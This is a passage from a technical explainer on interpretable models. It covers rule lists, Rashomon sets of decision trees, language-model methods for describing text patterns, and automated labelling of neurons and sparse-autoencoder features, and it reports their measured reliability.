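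In a falling rule list, which Fulton Wang and Cynthia Rudin introduced in 2015, the probabilities must also decrease from top to bottom. The Titanic list doesn't qualify because its first probability is the lowest. A falling version of the message list would start with late refunds at 84% (160 out of 190), continue with cancellations at 80%, and end with all other messages at 3.5%. The first two rules would both need the condition "no 'thanks'". Someone short of time can stop after the first few rules of a falling list and still have found the cases with the highest risk.

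Himabindu Lakkaraju, Stephen Bach and Jure Leskovec designed interpretable decision sets, published in 2016, so that people could read each rule separately. Their objective rewards accurate rules that together cover the data, and favours few rules with few conditions. It also penalises overlap, where several rules apply to the same example, and rewards having at least one rule for every possible answer. A learner that minimises only errors and the number of rules might produce rules for urgent messages and leave everything else to the default, while this objective would also favour a rule for messages that are not urgent.

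### What "else" costs the reader

The 44% in the Titanic list is easy to misread as the survival rate in third class. But the first rule has already dealt with the men, so 44% applies only to women and children in third class. In general, rule number k decides an input x if

condition k is true of x, and conditions 1, 2, …, k − 1 are all false of x

The tenth rule in a list therefore applies only if none of the first nine does, although the rule itself doesn't state this. Even in the message list, staff who were given only the third rule would treat "thanks for your help, but please cancel my account" as urgent. The full list does not, because an earlier rule applies first.

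The difficulty of reading a rule list depends on the rules' answers as well as their number. All three Broward County rules predict a new charge, so their order does not affect any prediction and each can be read alone. Only the default has to be read together with the others. Reading is harder when an earlier rule and a later one give different answers.

### When a rule is longer than the reason

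Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, use a stricter standard for explaining a single output. A subset-minimal reason is a set of the input's feature values that meets two requirements:

- These values guarantee the output, whatever values the other features take.
- If any one of them is removed, the rest no longer guarantee it.

The second rule decides the message "I asked for a refund a week ago, so cancel my account", but "refund" and "week" are not a sufficient reason, because adding "thanks" would change the answer. The decision has two subset-minimal reasons, which are that the message contains "refund" and "week" but not "thanks", and that it contains "cancel" but not "thanks". Someone who looked only at the second rule would miss that "thanks" had to be absent and that "cancel" could replace "refund" and "week".

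A rule can also check more features than it needs to. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva describe a function of four yes-or-no features that gives "yes" if the first two are both present or the last two are both present. They write it as a decision list by turning each path of a tree into a rule. For an input with the first, third and fourth features, the rule that applies checks all four, although the third and fourth are enough to give "yes".

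A computer can quickly find a subset-minimal reason for a tree's answer by dropping one condition at a time and checking whether the input could then reach a leaf with a different answer. Finding one for a decision list or rule set is NP-hard, because the rules can interact in many combinations. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva still used logic solvers to find every such reason for every example in 72 datasets, with lists of 6 to 2,055 rules. The reasons averaged one feature on some datasets and 15.8 features on another.

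These results weaken the case for long lists as explanations, but they have little bearing on the short lists that CORELS produces. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva excluded methods like CORELS partly because those methods produce lists with only a couple of rules. A person can work out the reasons for the four-line message list's outputs by hand. The form of a model is therefore a poor guide to whether people can explain its outputs, since a list with 2,000 rules gives a reader little help even though each rule is an if-then statement.

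### Redundant conditions and conflicting rules

*On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) checks how often widely used software produces rules with unnecessary conditions, and distinguishes two kinds. A condition is locally redundant if the rest of the rule implies it. For example, if only adults have a salary, a rule that requires a salary doesn't need the condition "age over 10". A condition is globally redundant if dropping it would extend the rule only to inputs that other rules with the same answer already cover. The condition that the analyst left out of the second rule in the message set was globally redundant.

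They examined classification trees from scikit-learn, a popular library that grows trees greedily. All 175 trees whose analysis finished within the time limit had globally redundant conditions, which made up 33% of the conditions on average and which a user may not need to read. Redundancy was lower with a program that searches for optimal trees. It affected 135 of 177 trees, and in those an average of 10% of the conditions were redundant.

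The more serious problem in rule sets is conflict, where two rules with different answers can apply to the same input. In sets learned by Orange, a data-mining program, about half of all pairs of rules with different answers could conflict, compared with 99% for Boomer, another rule learner. Boomer deliberately adds up the votes of many rules, which can make it accurate, but no single rule then explains an output. Siala and colleagues also found conflicts among the rules produced by Anchors, a method that explains one output of an opaque model with a single rule.

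The conflict percentages are calculated over all possible inputs, including combinations that may never occur. Two short rules about different features can nearly always apply together, so a figure of 50% does not mean that rules conflict in half of real cases. When rules do conflict, the user also needs to know the tie-breaking procedure, which the rules don't include.

If a rule set has no conflicting rules and no redundant conditions, any rule that overrides the default is itself a subset-minimal reason. Both rules in the message set qualify, so either can be used as is to answer a customer who asks why a message was urgent.

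### Many rules that fit equally well

At λ = 0.01, the two message lists have totals of 0.090 and 0.091, a difference equal to one message in 1,000. The objective prefers the shorter list, but hardly anyone would call that decisive. A Rashomon set contains all the models of a given type that come this close to the best, for example every model with

errors plus penalty ≤ (1 + ε) × the lowest possible value

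If the two-rule list is the best and ε is 0.03, the limit is 0.0927 and both lists are in the set. They disagree on 15 messages, all from customers who mention cancelling.

Researchers now try to compute the whole set of good models and let people choose from it. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) extended CORELS to do this. The task is difficult for trees because there are so many candidates. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, cite a calculation that 20 yes-or-no features allow about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ possible trees of depth 4, good and bad. The good ones can be numerous too. Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025), in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, note that a Rashomon set may contain more than 10¹² trees with just ten features and a depth of 4.

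Their algorithm, SORTD, therefore lists trees from best to worst. It keeps a sorted list of subtrees for each side of a split and combines them as needed. Suppose the two best left-hand subtrees score 0.10 and 0.40, and the two best right-hand ones score 0.10 and 0.32, where lower is better. The best combination scores 0.20. Switching to the second-best subtree on the left gives 0.50, and doing so on the right gives 0.42, so the tree scoring 0.42 comes next. A user can stop at any point and know that no better tree is missing. SORTD was up to 100 times faster than the previous exact method, which produced trees in no particular order.

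PRAXIS is much faster because it gives up the guarantee of finding every tree within the limit. For each possible split, it runs a fast approximate tree learner on the data on each side. If the two trees together exceed the limit, PRAXIS drops the split. Otherwise it searches each side in the same way, using whatever part of the limit the other side's tree leaves over. When it finds a better subtree on one side, it raises the limit for the other. Every tree it returns is within the overall limit, but it can miss a good tree if the fast learner does badly on some part of the data.

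Heile and colleagues compared running times for trees of depth up to 5, with λ = 0.02 and ε = 0.03:

| Dataset | Examples | Yes-or-no features | PRAXIS | SORTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 4,966 | 44 | 0.09 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Bank | 45,211 | 97 | 2.4 seconds | 30 minutes |
| Churn | 5,000 | 472 | 35 seconds | 34 hours |
| Higgs | 11,000,000 | 84 | 40 minutes | did not finish |

They also measured recall, the share of the true Rashomon set that PRAXIS found, on 22 datasets where an exact method could compute the full set. Average recall was at least 0.98 on every dataset and 1.000 on most. Recall is unknown on problems that exact methods cannot solve, such as Higgs. PRAXIS can also be used to learn a single tree. With ε = 0.03, its best tree matched the proven optimum on every dataset where both PRAXIS and an exact solver finished.

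In *Falling Trees*, Babbar, Boner and colleagues (2026) compute a Rashomon set for falling trees, a form between decision lists and trees. A falling tree may branch, but along any path from the root, leaves that split off early must have higher risks than those further down. Their algorithm, GRAVITree, minimises errors plus a penalty for each test that leads to further tests on both sides. A tree with no such test is a decision list, so a high penalty gives lists and a low one allows more branching.

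The falling requirement also speeds up the search. If the share of positive cases in a branch is higher than in the last leaf above it, at least one leaf further down must break the rule, so GRAVITree can discard the branch. In tests, falling trees reached a decision on positive cases in fewer steps than other methods, with similar or better accuracy. Babbar and colleagues argue that the full set also lets a doctor filter out every tree that uses an implausible test and look at what remains. With earlier methods, the doctor received one falling list, raised objections and then received another.

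A Rashomon set can be large even when its models make much the same predictions. The three-word message score can be written as a four-leaf tree that tests the words in any order. The six possible orders produce six trees with the same errors and the same penalty, and all six give the same output for every possible message. To find out whether the choice between models affects anyone, one has to compare their outputs.

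When similarly accurate models give different outputs, the data alone are not enough to choose between them. A hospital or a court can choose the one that is fairer or easier to check, and a large set of accurate models is more likely to include a simple one. But a large set also limits what anyone can learn from a single model. One good message list includes the "cancel" rule and the other doesn't, so leaving the rule out doesn't show that it is unimportant. The same is true of snoring, which is absent from SLIM's apnea score. To judge whether a feature matters, researchers can check how much the good models rely on it across the whole set.

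Two surrogate lists may imitate the classifier almost equally well and still give a customer different reasons for the same answer.

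## Generating a verbal description of a pattern

So far, every rule and point score for the message classifier tests for single words, because the analyst chose words as features. Suppose most of the messages the classifier marks come from customers who have written before and are still waiting for an answer. Customers can say this in hundreds of ways, so no single word captures it. Someone who read 50 of the messages might notice the pattern and describe it as "complains about not getting a reply", and a language model can now do the same.

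In their 2024 position paper, Singh and colleagues argue that natural-language descriptions widen the range of patterns people can explain. Sparse linear models and small trees have worked poorly on text, because each message contains few of the possible words and its meaning depends on how those words combine. A sentence can describe a pattern in text in as much detail as the reader needs. Natural language can also describe data that most people cannot read, such as DNA sequences, and the reader can ask follow-up questions.

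They also see two main problems with language models, which are confabulation (the hallucinated claims mentioned earlier) and size. The models are too big for anyone to inspect, and every word they produce takes a lot of computation. Companies also offer many of them only as an online service that hides the weights. An analyst who uses one on the message classifier is explaining an opaque model with a larger opaque model. Researchers therefore treat a generated description as a guess and test it against data.

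### Propose and test

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, start from two groups of texts and look for a phrase that fits group 1 better than group 0. For the message classifier, group 1 would be the 200 messages it marks and group 0 the other 800. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train an ordinary text classifier to tell the two groups apart, and use it to find texts that are typical of each group.
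2. Put five texts from each group into a prompt and have GPT-3 complete the sentence "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1 …".
3. Do this for 30 selections of texts, some limited to the most typical ones, and take two completions each time. This gives 60 candidate descriptions.
4. Show a second language model, the verifier, one text from each group and ask whether the candidate fits text A better than text B. Repeat the question with the texts swapped, and do this for 400 random pairs.
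5. Rank the candidates by how well the verifier's answers separate the groups, and keep the best five.

A GPT-3 prompt could fit only about ten texts, so each candidate is a guess from very little data. The verifier makes up for this by checking the guess on many more texts. Zhong and colleagues also cut off each completion at the first comma or full stop so that each candidate contains only one claim.

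The quantity they want to maximise depends on human judgement:

accuracy of s = share of pairs (x₁, x₀) in which people find that s fits x₁ better than x₀

Here x₁ comes from group 1 and x₀ from group 0. Asking people about every pair would be expensive, so the verifier's answers stand in for theirs. Write V(s, a, b) = 1 if the verifier answers that s fits a better than b, and 0 if not. Then

score for one pair = ½ × (V(s, x₁, x₀) − V(s, x₀, x₁) + 1)

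A verifier that always answers yes gets ½ on every pair, which is no better than tossing a coin.

Zhong and colleagues tried this on 54 text-classification tasks that had human-written descriptions. They counted a success if one of the five best candidates meant the same, or nearly the same, as the human description. A 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 without a verifier succeeded on 4 tasks (7%). Adding the verifier raised this to 17, and training GPT-3 on 302 example descriptions raised it to 33 (61%). A 175-billion-parameter version succeeded on 41 (76%). Repeating memorised examples cannot explain the gain, because a system that could only choose among the training descriptions succeeded on 10 tasks.

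Some generated descriptions were better than the human ones. Researchers had used one dataset to test whether models can tell subjective from objective sentences. The procedure described the "objective" group as "is a plot summary of a film" and the "subjective" group as "is a quote from a film review". The compilers had taken the sentences from those two sources.

For a dataset of spam, one description was "has a higher number of hyperlinks". Zhong and colleagues then gave ten of their own research messages, all containing links, to a classifier trained on that dataset. The classifier marked all ten as spam, but marked none as spam after the links were removed. This is stronger evidence than a high rank, because a description of the data led to a prediction about a model that held when they changed the input.

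### Asking for a relevant difference

Two groups of texts usually differ in many ways. The urgent messages may also be shorter, or contain more spelling mistakes, and a manager may not care. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, therefore add the user's goal to the prompt, for example "comparing the side effects of drug A and drug B". Their system, D5, produces natural-language predicates, which are phrases that are true or false of a single text, such as "mentions feelings of paranoia". A predicate h is valid if it is true more often in group A than in group B:

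validity of h = average of T(h, x) over group A − average of T(h, x) over group B

T(h, x) is how certain people are that h is true of text x, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over three crowdworkers.

Suppose "complains about not getting a reply" is true of 70% of the 200 messages that the classifier marks and 20% of the other 800. Its validity is 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50. The pairwise accuracy from the earlier procedure would be (1 + 0.50)/2 = 75%, counting a pair as half correct when the predicate fits both texts or neither. But a clerk who used the description to predict the classifier's output would be right about 140 of the marked messages and 640 of the others, a fidelity of 78%. Predicting that no message is marked would give 80%. Validity gives both groups equal weight whatever their size, so a phrase can capture a large difference between the groups and still be a poor substitute for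 the model.

A valid description can also be useless. For example, if group A contains the essays with higher grades, "achieves higher scores" is valid but doesn't help a teacher understand their style. D5's developers therefore rate relevance to the goal separately, from 0 to 2. 79% of GPT-3's candidates got the top rating when the prompt included the goal, compared with 52% when it didn't.

To see whether D5 finds the right answer, they built 300 artificial problems. In each, the groups differ completely in one irrelevant respect, such as language, and often less sharply in the respect that the goal asks about, such as topic. A success meant that the system's single answer had the same meaning as the known one:

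| | GPT-3 proposes | GPT-4 proposes |
|---|---|---|
| No goal, no check | 1% | 5% |
| Goal only | 4% | 8% |
| Check only | 2% | 15% |
| Goal and check | 12% | 27% |

Without the check, the system picked one of its candidates at random. When the prompt included the goal, GPT-3 with the check did better than GPT-4 without it, so checking the candidates mattered more here than using a better model to generate them.

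D5 produced 3,296 descriptions for 675 real problems. Crowdworkers checked 21 of them on texts the system had not used, at a cost of about $70 per description. Thirteen passed, after a statistical correction that still allows about one in ten of the passing descriptions to be a fluke. The 21 were hand-picked partly because they looked likely to pass, so the pass rate can't be used to estimate how many of the other 3,275 are true.

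One of the 13 is that reviews of Air Canada's low-cost subsidiary more often contain complaints about legroom than reviews of the main airline do. The system's checking model estimated the validity of this description at 0.38, while the crowdworkers' answers gave 0.16. The model's figure was also higher in the other four cases that the paper discusses in detail, and in most it was more than double. Part of the gap may come from selecting candidates by testing them on the same half of the data that inspired them, since a pattern that looks strong there will tend to look weaker in new texts. The model's ranking of the descriptions was more reliable than its validity estimates, and had a correlation of 0.71 with the crowdworkers' ranking.

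A true description of a difference may still be misleading. For example, women's accounts of happy moments mentioned children or family more often than men's did. Zhong and colleagues point out that women might mention people of all kinds more often, in which case the description would wrongly single out family.

### A prompt as the description

D5 asks a model whether a description is true of each text. A different test is whether the description helps a model get the answers right. Singh, Morris and colleagues (2022), in *iPrompt*, search for the instruction that best helps a language model predict the data, and offer that instruction as the explanation. The score of a candidate s is

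sum over all examples of log p(s combined with the example's input and answer)

where p is the probability that the language model gives to the combined text. The method relies on the assumption that an accurate instruction makes the right answers more probable.

For a dataset containing the examples "2 5 → 7" and "3 1 → 4", iPrompt gives a language model some of the examples and has it propose instructions such as "Combine the numbers", "Return the output" and "Sum in order". iPrompt scores these and keeps the best, perhaps "Combine the numbers" and "Sum in order". It then cuts each of these off at a random point and has the model write new endings, so "Sum" might become "Sum the numbers" or "Sum all inputs". It repeats the cycle until the scores stop improving.

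Singh and colleagues tested this with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on datasets whose rule they knew. The table shows how often the top-ranked instruction contained a correct keyword, such as "add" or "sum" for addition:

| Datasets | iPrompt | AutoPrompt | Asking the model once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 60% | 13% | 3% |
| 10 language tasks | 37% | 7% | 1% |
| 20 other language tasks | 28% | 8% | 1% |

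AutoPrompt, an older method, swaps individual words to raise the score and usually produces gibberish. The keyword test is lenient, since it counts "Create a function named 'sum" as a correct description of addition. But GPT-J could not do many of the tasks even with the correct instruction, and for those tasks the score can't be used to identify that instruction.

Without the repeated cutting and rewriting, iPrompt almost never found the rule. It did nearly as badly on arithmetic when the scoring prompt also contained solved examples. A model can work out the rule from these examples, so the wording of the instruction makes little difference to the score.

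An instruction can also score well without describing anything. For film reviews, iPrompt generated "To summarize this review! :". GPT-3 classified reviews as positive or negative more accurately with this prompt than with comparable prompts written by people, but readers learn nothing from it about what separates positive reviews from negative ones. The search finds whatever wording works on a particular language model, and that wording may not be informative to people.

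The method did better with chemicals. When it was given the names of some compounds that were toxic to a particular biological target and others that were harmless, its top instruction mentioned toxicity in 67% of runs. Toxicity never came up in 36 control runs where the model proposed instructions without seeing any compounds. This shows that the data guided the search, although toxicity was a known property and the model had probably read about many of the compounds. When the inputs were raw protein sequences, a correct keyword appeared in the five best instructions in only 25% of runs on one dataset and 17% on another, compared with 5% for the control.

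### From a dataset to a function

Any function that turns a text into a number can divide texts into two groups, those with high outputs and the rest. The function may be a whole classifier, a neuron inside a language model, or a statistical model of how a small region of the brain responds to speech. *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) presents SASC, a method that describes such functions and only needs to run them.

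If the message classifier gives each message an urgency score, SASC would first run it on every three-word phrase in a large collection of text. It takes 30 phrases at random from the 50 with the highest scores and has GPT-3 summarise what they have in common, which gives five candidate explanations. For each candidate, GPT-3 then writes ten sentences that match it and ten that are unrelated. SASC runs the classifier on these new sentences and calculates

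explanation score = (average output for matching sentences − average output for unrelated ones) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the function's output on ordinary text. SASC returns the candidate with the highest score.

Singh and colleagues built 54 functions that each respond to a known topic, such as mathematics, and judged by hand whether the explanation named it:

| Setting | SASC | Summary without scoring |
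|---|---|---|
| Phrases from relevant texts | 88% | 75% |
| Phrases from a random dataset | 67% | 54% |
| Random noise added to the outputs | 68% | 46% |

Explanations with higher scores were more often right. Several of the wrong ones were too general, such as "language" for a function that responded to ungrammatical text.

The scoring step cannot detect an explanation that is too narrow. If the classifier gives high scores to both late refunds and cancellations, an explanation that mentions only late refunds will still pass, because sentences about late refunds will get high scores. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that SASC describes only what produces the largest outputs and assumes that a short phrase can describe it.

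*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) is a harder test with more than 2,000 functions. Some calculate with numbers or rearrange letters. Others give a high output for words about a certain topic, or return a fact such as a country's capital. Many have complications, such as returning "undefined" for every country in South America. A language model chooses inputs, runs the function on them and uses the outputs to decide what to try next. In one run, GPT-4 tried everyday words, got a high output for "car", tested trains, boats and aircraft, and correctly described the function as responding to ground transport.

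The best agent still failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. It often missed small regions where a function behaved differently, and it tended to begin with common words like "apple" and "dog", which reveal nothing about a function that responds to spiders. Giving GPT-4 a few starting examples raised its score from 56% to 89% on functions that respond to a topic, and from 78% to 92% on factual relations. With the examples but no experiments of its own, it scored 89% on topics and 74% on factual relations, so the experiments improved its score only on factual relations.

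The descriptions' scores also depended on the test. For functions that rearrange letters, a second language model used GPT-4's descriptions to choose the matching input–output pair from three options, and it was right 82% of the time (guessing gives 33%). When GPT-4 wrote its explanation as computer code, the code reproduced the function's output exactly for only 23% of functions. A vague description can be enough to identify the right pair without specifying the exact output.

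Letting models run experiments did not prevent confabulation either. One numerical function falls from 9.7 to 0.7 near x = 5.7. GPT-4 ran it on every whole number from −50 to 50 and got 8.05 at 5 and 1.23 at 7. It then wrote that the fall was between −6 and 0, which contradicts those outputs. Weaker models often made up outputs without running the function.

Later agents design and run more elaborate experiments, including on the internal parts of language models. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) found that apparent agreement between an agent's explanations and human-written ones can hide serious problems in the evaluation.

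### How reliable the descriptions are now

GPT-3 and GPT-4 are long out of date, so their success rates are a poor guide to what current models can do. The procedures for testing descriptions have also become stricter. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau et al., 2026) compares a language model with a modified version of itself. For each group of related prompts, one model reads about 20 pairs of answers and describes how the two versions differ. A second model then reads the description and an answer to a new prompt, without being told which version wrote the answer, and rates on a scale from 0 to 100 which version the answer fits better. A description passes if these ratings distinguish the two versions after a correction for the number of descriptions tested.

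To check the method, Pope and colleagues instructed one version to adopt a personality trait and gave the other no such instruction. They tested 36 traits, four times each, using prompts about unrelated traits. In every run, at least one description that passed named the assigned trait. Almost 99% of the descriptions passed, but only 65% named the assigned trait. The others mostly described related traits and still separated the versions well, with an average AUC of 0.90. A description can therefore pass a demanding test on new data without identifying what the researchers changed.

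The test rejects differences that are not there. Pope and colleagues compared Llama 2 with a version trained to forget Harry Potter. None of the 135 differences proposed from prompts about values and personality passed. About 10 of 50 passed on prompts asking for facts about people and things, where the modified model more often left answers blank or got them wrong. The effect was small, but an auditor using only the personality prompts would have missed it.

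In another case, ten edits to the facts stored in a Llama 3 model, some about places such as Tirana, had a side effect that a researcher would hardly have thought to look for. The model's answers kept drifting towards Albania and the Soviet Union, even when it was asked about entertainers. A standard yes-or-no personality test showed almost no change.

These descriptions tend to be long, because each additional difference the proposing model lists may help the second model tell the versions apart. Pope and colleagues warn that a description can pass even if some of its clauses are false. The 2022 procedure avoided this problem by stopping at the first comma, but it missed anything that takes more than one clause to say.

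The new procedure costs about $0.09 per description, compared with about $70 for D5's human checks. This largely resolves the cost concern for an audit of this size, but the saving comes from replacing human judges with a language model, so the model's errors affect the result.

### Chance patterns and missed ones

A system that tries enough descriptions will find some that fit by luck. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, measured how often this happens when an auditor looks for the kinds of question a language model gets wrong. Their candidates were yes-or-no properties chosen in advance, such as "needs several lookups", but the problem is the same for generated ones. They shuffled the model's errors at random, so any remaining pattern was a coincidence. With 41 candidate properties, their selection method found at least one pattern in 23% of the shuffled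 datasets. Requiring the pattern to hold up in a separate half of the data reduced this to 8.5%. With a standard correction for multiple tests, the rate was 4.6% before this second check and 1.4% after it.

Strict checks need a lot of data. With 55 to 80 examples in each half, Repantis and colleagues' method confirmed a real difference of 10 percentage points less than 4% of the time. The difference had to be at least 36 points for the method to confirm it 80% of the time. The five D5 discoveries mentioned above had human-judged differences of 8 to 16 points. An audit this small would usually miss patterns of that size, so finding no pattern in a few dozen examples is weak evidence that none exists.

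Another way to get better candidate descriptions is to find patterns before asking a language model to describe them. Movva and colleagues (2025) use a sparse autoencoder, a network that turns each text into a long list of numbers, nearly all zero. Each number ideally stands for one concept. A method such as the lasso picks the numbers that best predict an outcome, and a language model then describes the texts in which those numbers are high. According to *Position* (2025), this produced more statistically significant descriptions than prompting a language model directly, and people found them more helpful.

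*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to compare chatbots and reports a measured gap with each description. For example, Grok-4 asks the user for more context more often than GPT-5 does, with a gap of 45.6 points. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found that a simpler method was competitive with the sparse autoencoder on 1,000 real user prompts, so the autoencoder may not be necessary for this purpose. In the simpler method, a language model lists the differences between two chatbots' answers to each prompt, a program groups similar differences, and the language model summarises each group.

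Selecting patterns with a statistical model also makes it possible to account for other variables. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) does this with variables that the researcher names. In the happy-moments example, a researcher could look for differences between men and women that remain after allowing for age or marital status. This removes some misleading explanations, but only those involving variables that someone has thought of and measured.

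Several descriptions often fit the same data, just as several rule lists do. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gave language models problems for which a computer can list every explanation consistent with the observations. Most of the models' explanations were valid, but when more valid explanations existed, the models repeated themselves more and found a smaller share of them. An analyst who asks for ten descriptions of the urgent messages may get ten true sentences about slow replies, without any mention of cancellations.

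## How exactly words describe a network's internal parts

Procedures that propose and test descriptions need only a model's inputs and outputs. If the message classifier is a neural network and the analyst has its weights, the analyst can also look at the intermediate numbers the network calculates and try to describe them in words.

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. Every layer of the network updates the list, and the list for one token at one layer is called an activation. Each layer contains a feed-forward network, which calculates thousands of intermediate numbers, called neurons, and uses them to change the list. Neurons can be hard to name because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of text, as Feldhus and Kopf (2025) point out in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept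 Descriptions*. Networks represent more properties than they have neurons, so the properties share neurons.

### A sparse formula without names

Researchers try to untangle these overlaps with a sparse autoencoder, the kind of extra network that Movva and colleagues used to find patterns in texts. It approximates an activation x by a weighted sum:

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a direction, a fixed list of numbers as long as x, and b is a fixed starting list. The encoder, the first half of the network, calculates the weights z from x. The decoder then multiplies each direction by its weight and adds the results to b. Training brings x̂ as close as possible to x while keeping nearly all the z's at zero, for example by keeping only the 32 largest. Researchers call each z a feature because it measures some property of the text, although nobody chose the property in advance.

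A transcoder has the same two halves but learns to predict a feed-forward network's output from that network's input, so it can replace the network inside the model.

The formula for any one token is short enough to read, but its numbers don't belong to known words such as "refund", as they did in the three-word message score. An analyst who learns that feature 4,712 has the value 3.1 still has to find out what that feature responds to. It may not respond to anything a person would recognise, because training rewards only the reconstruction. There are also too many features for people to inspect by hand, typically 16,384 to 262,144 per autoencoder according to *DECODE* (2026).

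### Writing the names and scoring them

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the naming for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the procedure:

1. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and pick the 20 on which the neuron is most active.
2. Show GPT-4 these texts with the neuron's values, and ask for a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
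3. Give another copy of GPT-4, the simulator, only the explanation and some text, and have it predict the neuron's value at each token.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the actual values.

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron, and 0 means they are unrelated to it. Fewer than 1% of the explanations scored 0.8 or more, and the average for neurons in layer 10 was 0.147.

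These explanations describe only the text that activates a neuron. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that is active at full stops. It might be preparing a capital letter for the next word or counting sentences, and the explanation "responds to full stops" would fit both.

### What a high score can miss

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, examined 300 of the explanations that had scored at least 0.8. They treated each one as a claim that the neuron is active on everything in the explanation's denotation and on nothing else. GPT-3.5 wrote sentences containing examples of the concept, and the researchers also collected texts on which the neuron was in fact active. They then calculated

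precision = share of inputs covered by the explanation on which the neuron is active

recall = share of inputs on which the neuron is active that the explanation covers

Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. One neuron labeled "days of the week" did not activate on "Thursday" in a test sentence. Within this group, higher GPT-4 scores did not correlate with better precision and recall (the correlation was −0.1), but all the scores were between 0.8 and 1, so a correlation would be hard to detect.

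The reason a wrong label can score well is that the test used only ten texts, five with the neuron's highest values and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds to "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about half of what it covers. But if "2001" occurs in one text in 1,000, the chance that it turns up in five random texts is

1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵ ≈ 0.5%

In the other 99.5% of cases, the label can get a perfect score.

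Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the neurons as their labels suggest. For example, to test a neuron labelled "years", a researcher records its value while the model reads "The year after 2000 is", and then sets the neuron to that value while the model reads "The year after 2023 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001 instead of 2024. The actual tests used groups of neurons with similar labels, and tasks such as changing the tense of a verb or naming a country's capital. Neurons chosen by label changed the answers about as often as randomly chosen ones, except for neurons with labels about numbers, which did somewhat better. Neurons chosen because their values tracked the relevant words did far better than either group, which shows that the labels had failed to identify relevant neurons.

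Some of the errors came from the vagueness of English. One label was "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", and a reader cannot tell whether it includes question marks. More than 30% of Bills and colleagues' labels contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues considered limiting the labels to a stricter kind of English, but people would then need training to read them. They preferred a programming language, which would make it exact what each label refers to but lose the main advantage of a label, that anyone can read it.

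### Stricter tests

The pipelines have since moved from neurons to autoencoder features, and from predicting exact activations to answering easier questions. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced five scores that take less compute. In one, detection, a language model reads a label and several texts and decides in which texts the feature is active. In another, fuzzing, some tokens are marked, and the model decides whether they are the ones the label describes.

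Researchers have also changed which examples they use to write and test labels. Labels based only on the most active texts can be too narrow, so *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also includes texts from each quarter of the feature's active range. Two language models write labels, and each tests the other's. The test includes texts on which the feature is inactive but a similar feature is active, so a vague label that fits both features loses points. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) limits each label to 20 words and checks whether a model can use it to predict how active the feature is, from "inactive" up through several levels.

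Labels fit a feature's weak activations least well. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026, first published in 2024), Claude 3 Opus rated how well labels matched about 1,000 activations for each of several features. The strong activations all fitted the labels closely, but weaker ones often came from texts that were only related to the label. *Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that this poorer fit matters little because the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most.

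Plausible but wrong labels are still common enough to cause problems. *SAEExplainer* (2026) discusses a feature whose public label concerned web development. Text written to fit that label did not activate the feature, which responded to code in the programming language Dart. Another feature's label concerned third-person singular verbs, but it actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), researchers trained a model to explain features and compared its answers with automatic labels. When they reviewed 100 answers that had scored zero, they traced 43.5% of the errors to poor automatic labels and 27% to the model they were testing.

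*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that most of the variation in description scores comes from choices in the labelling and scoring pipeline, so scores from different pipelines are hard to compare.

OpenAI's full-stop problem applies to features too. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, had an agent describe both what activates a feature and how changing the feature affects the model's output. When both descriptions were reliable, they differed in meaning for 70.7% of features. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, skip the example texts and calculate from the weights which tokens a feature makes more likely. One feature in the model Gemma 2 9B promotes "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and similar words. Only about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models promoted such a coherent group. Liu and Deng paired these features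 with comparable ones that promoted no coherent group. In at least 88% of pairs, switching off the coherent feature had the larger effect on the predicted token. A label such as "cold things" therefore accurately describes part of what the feature does, but most features may have no such label.

### Replacing a layer's encoder with its labels

A complete description of when a feature is active should be able to replace the encoder, which computes the feature's activations. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tested this in Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They trained a transcoder to imitate the feed-forward network in the model's sixth layer. The transcoder had 32,768 features, of which 32 were active for any given token. An automated pipeline then wrote a one-sentence label for each feature.

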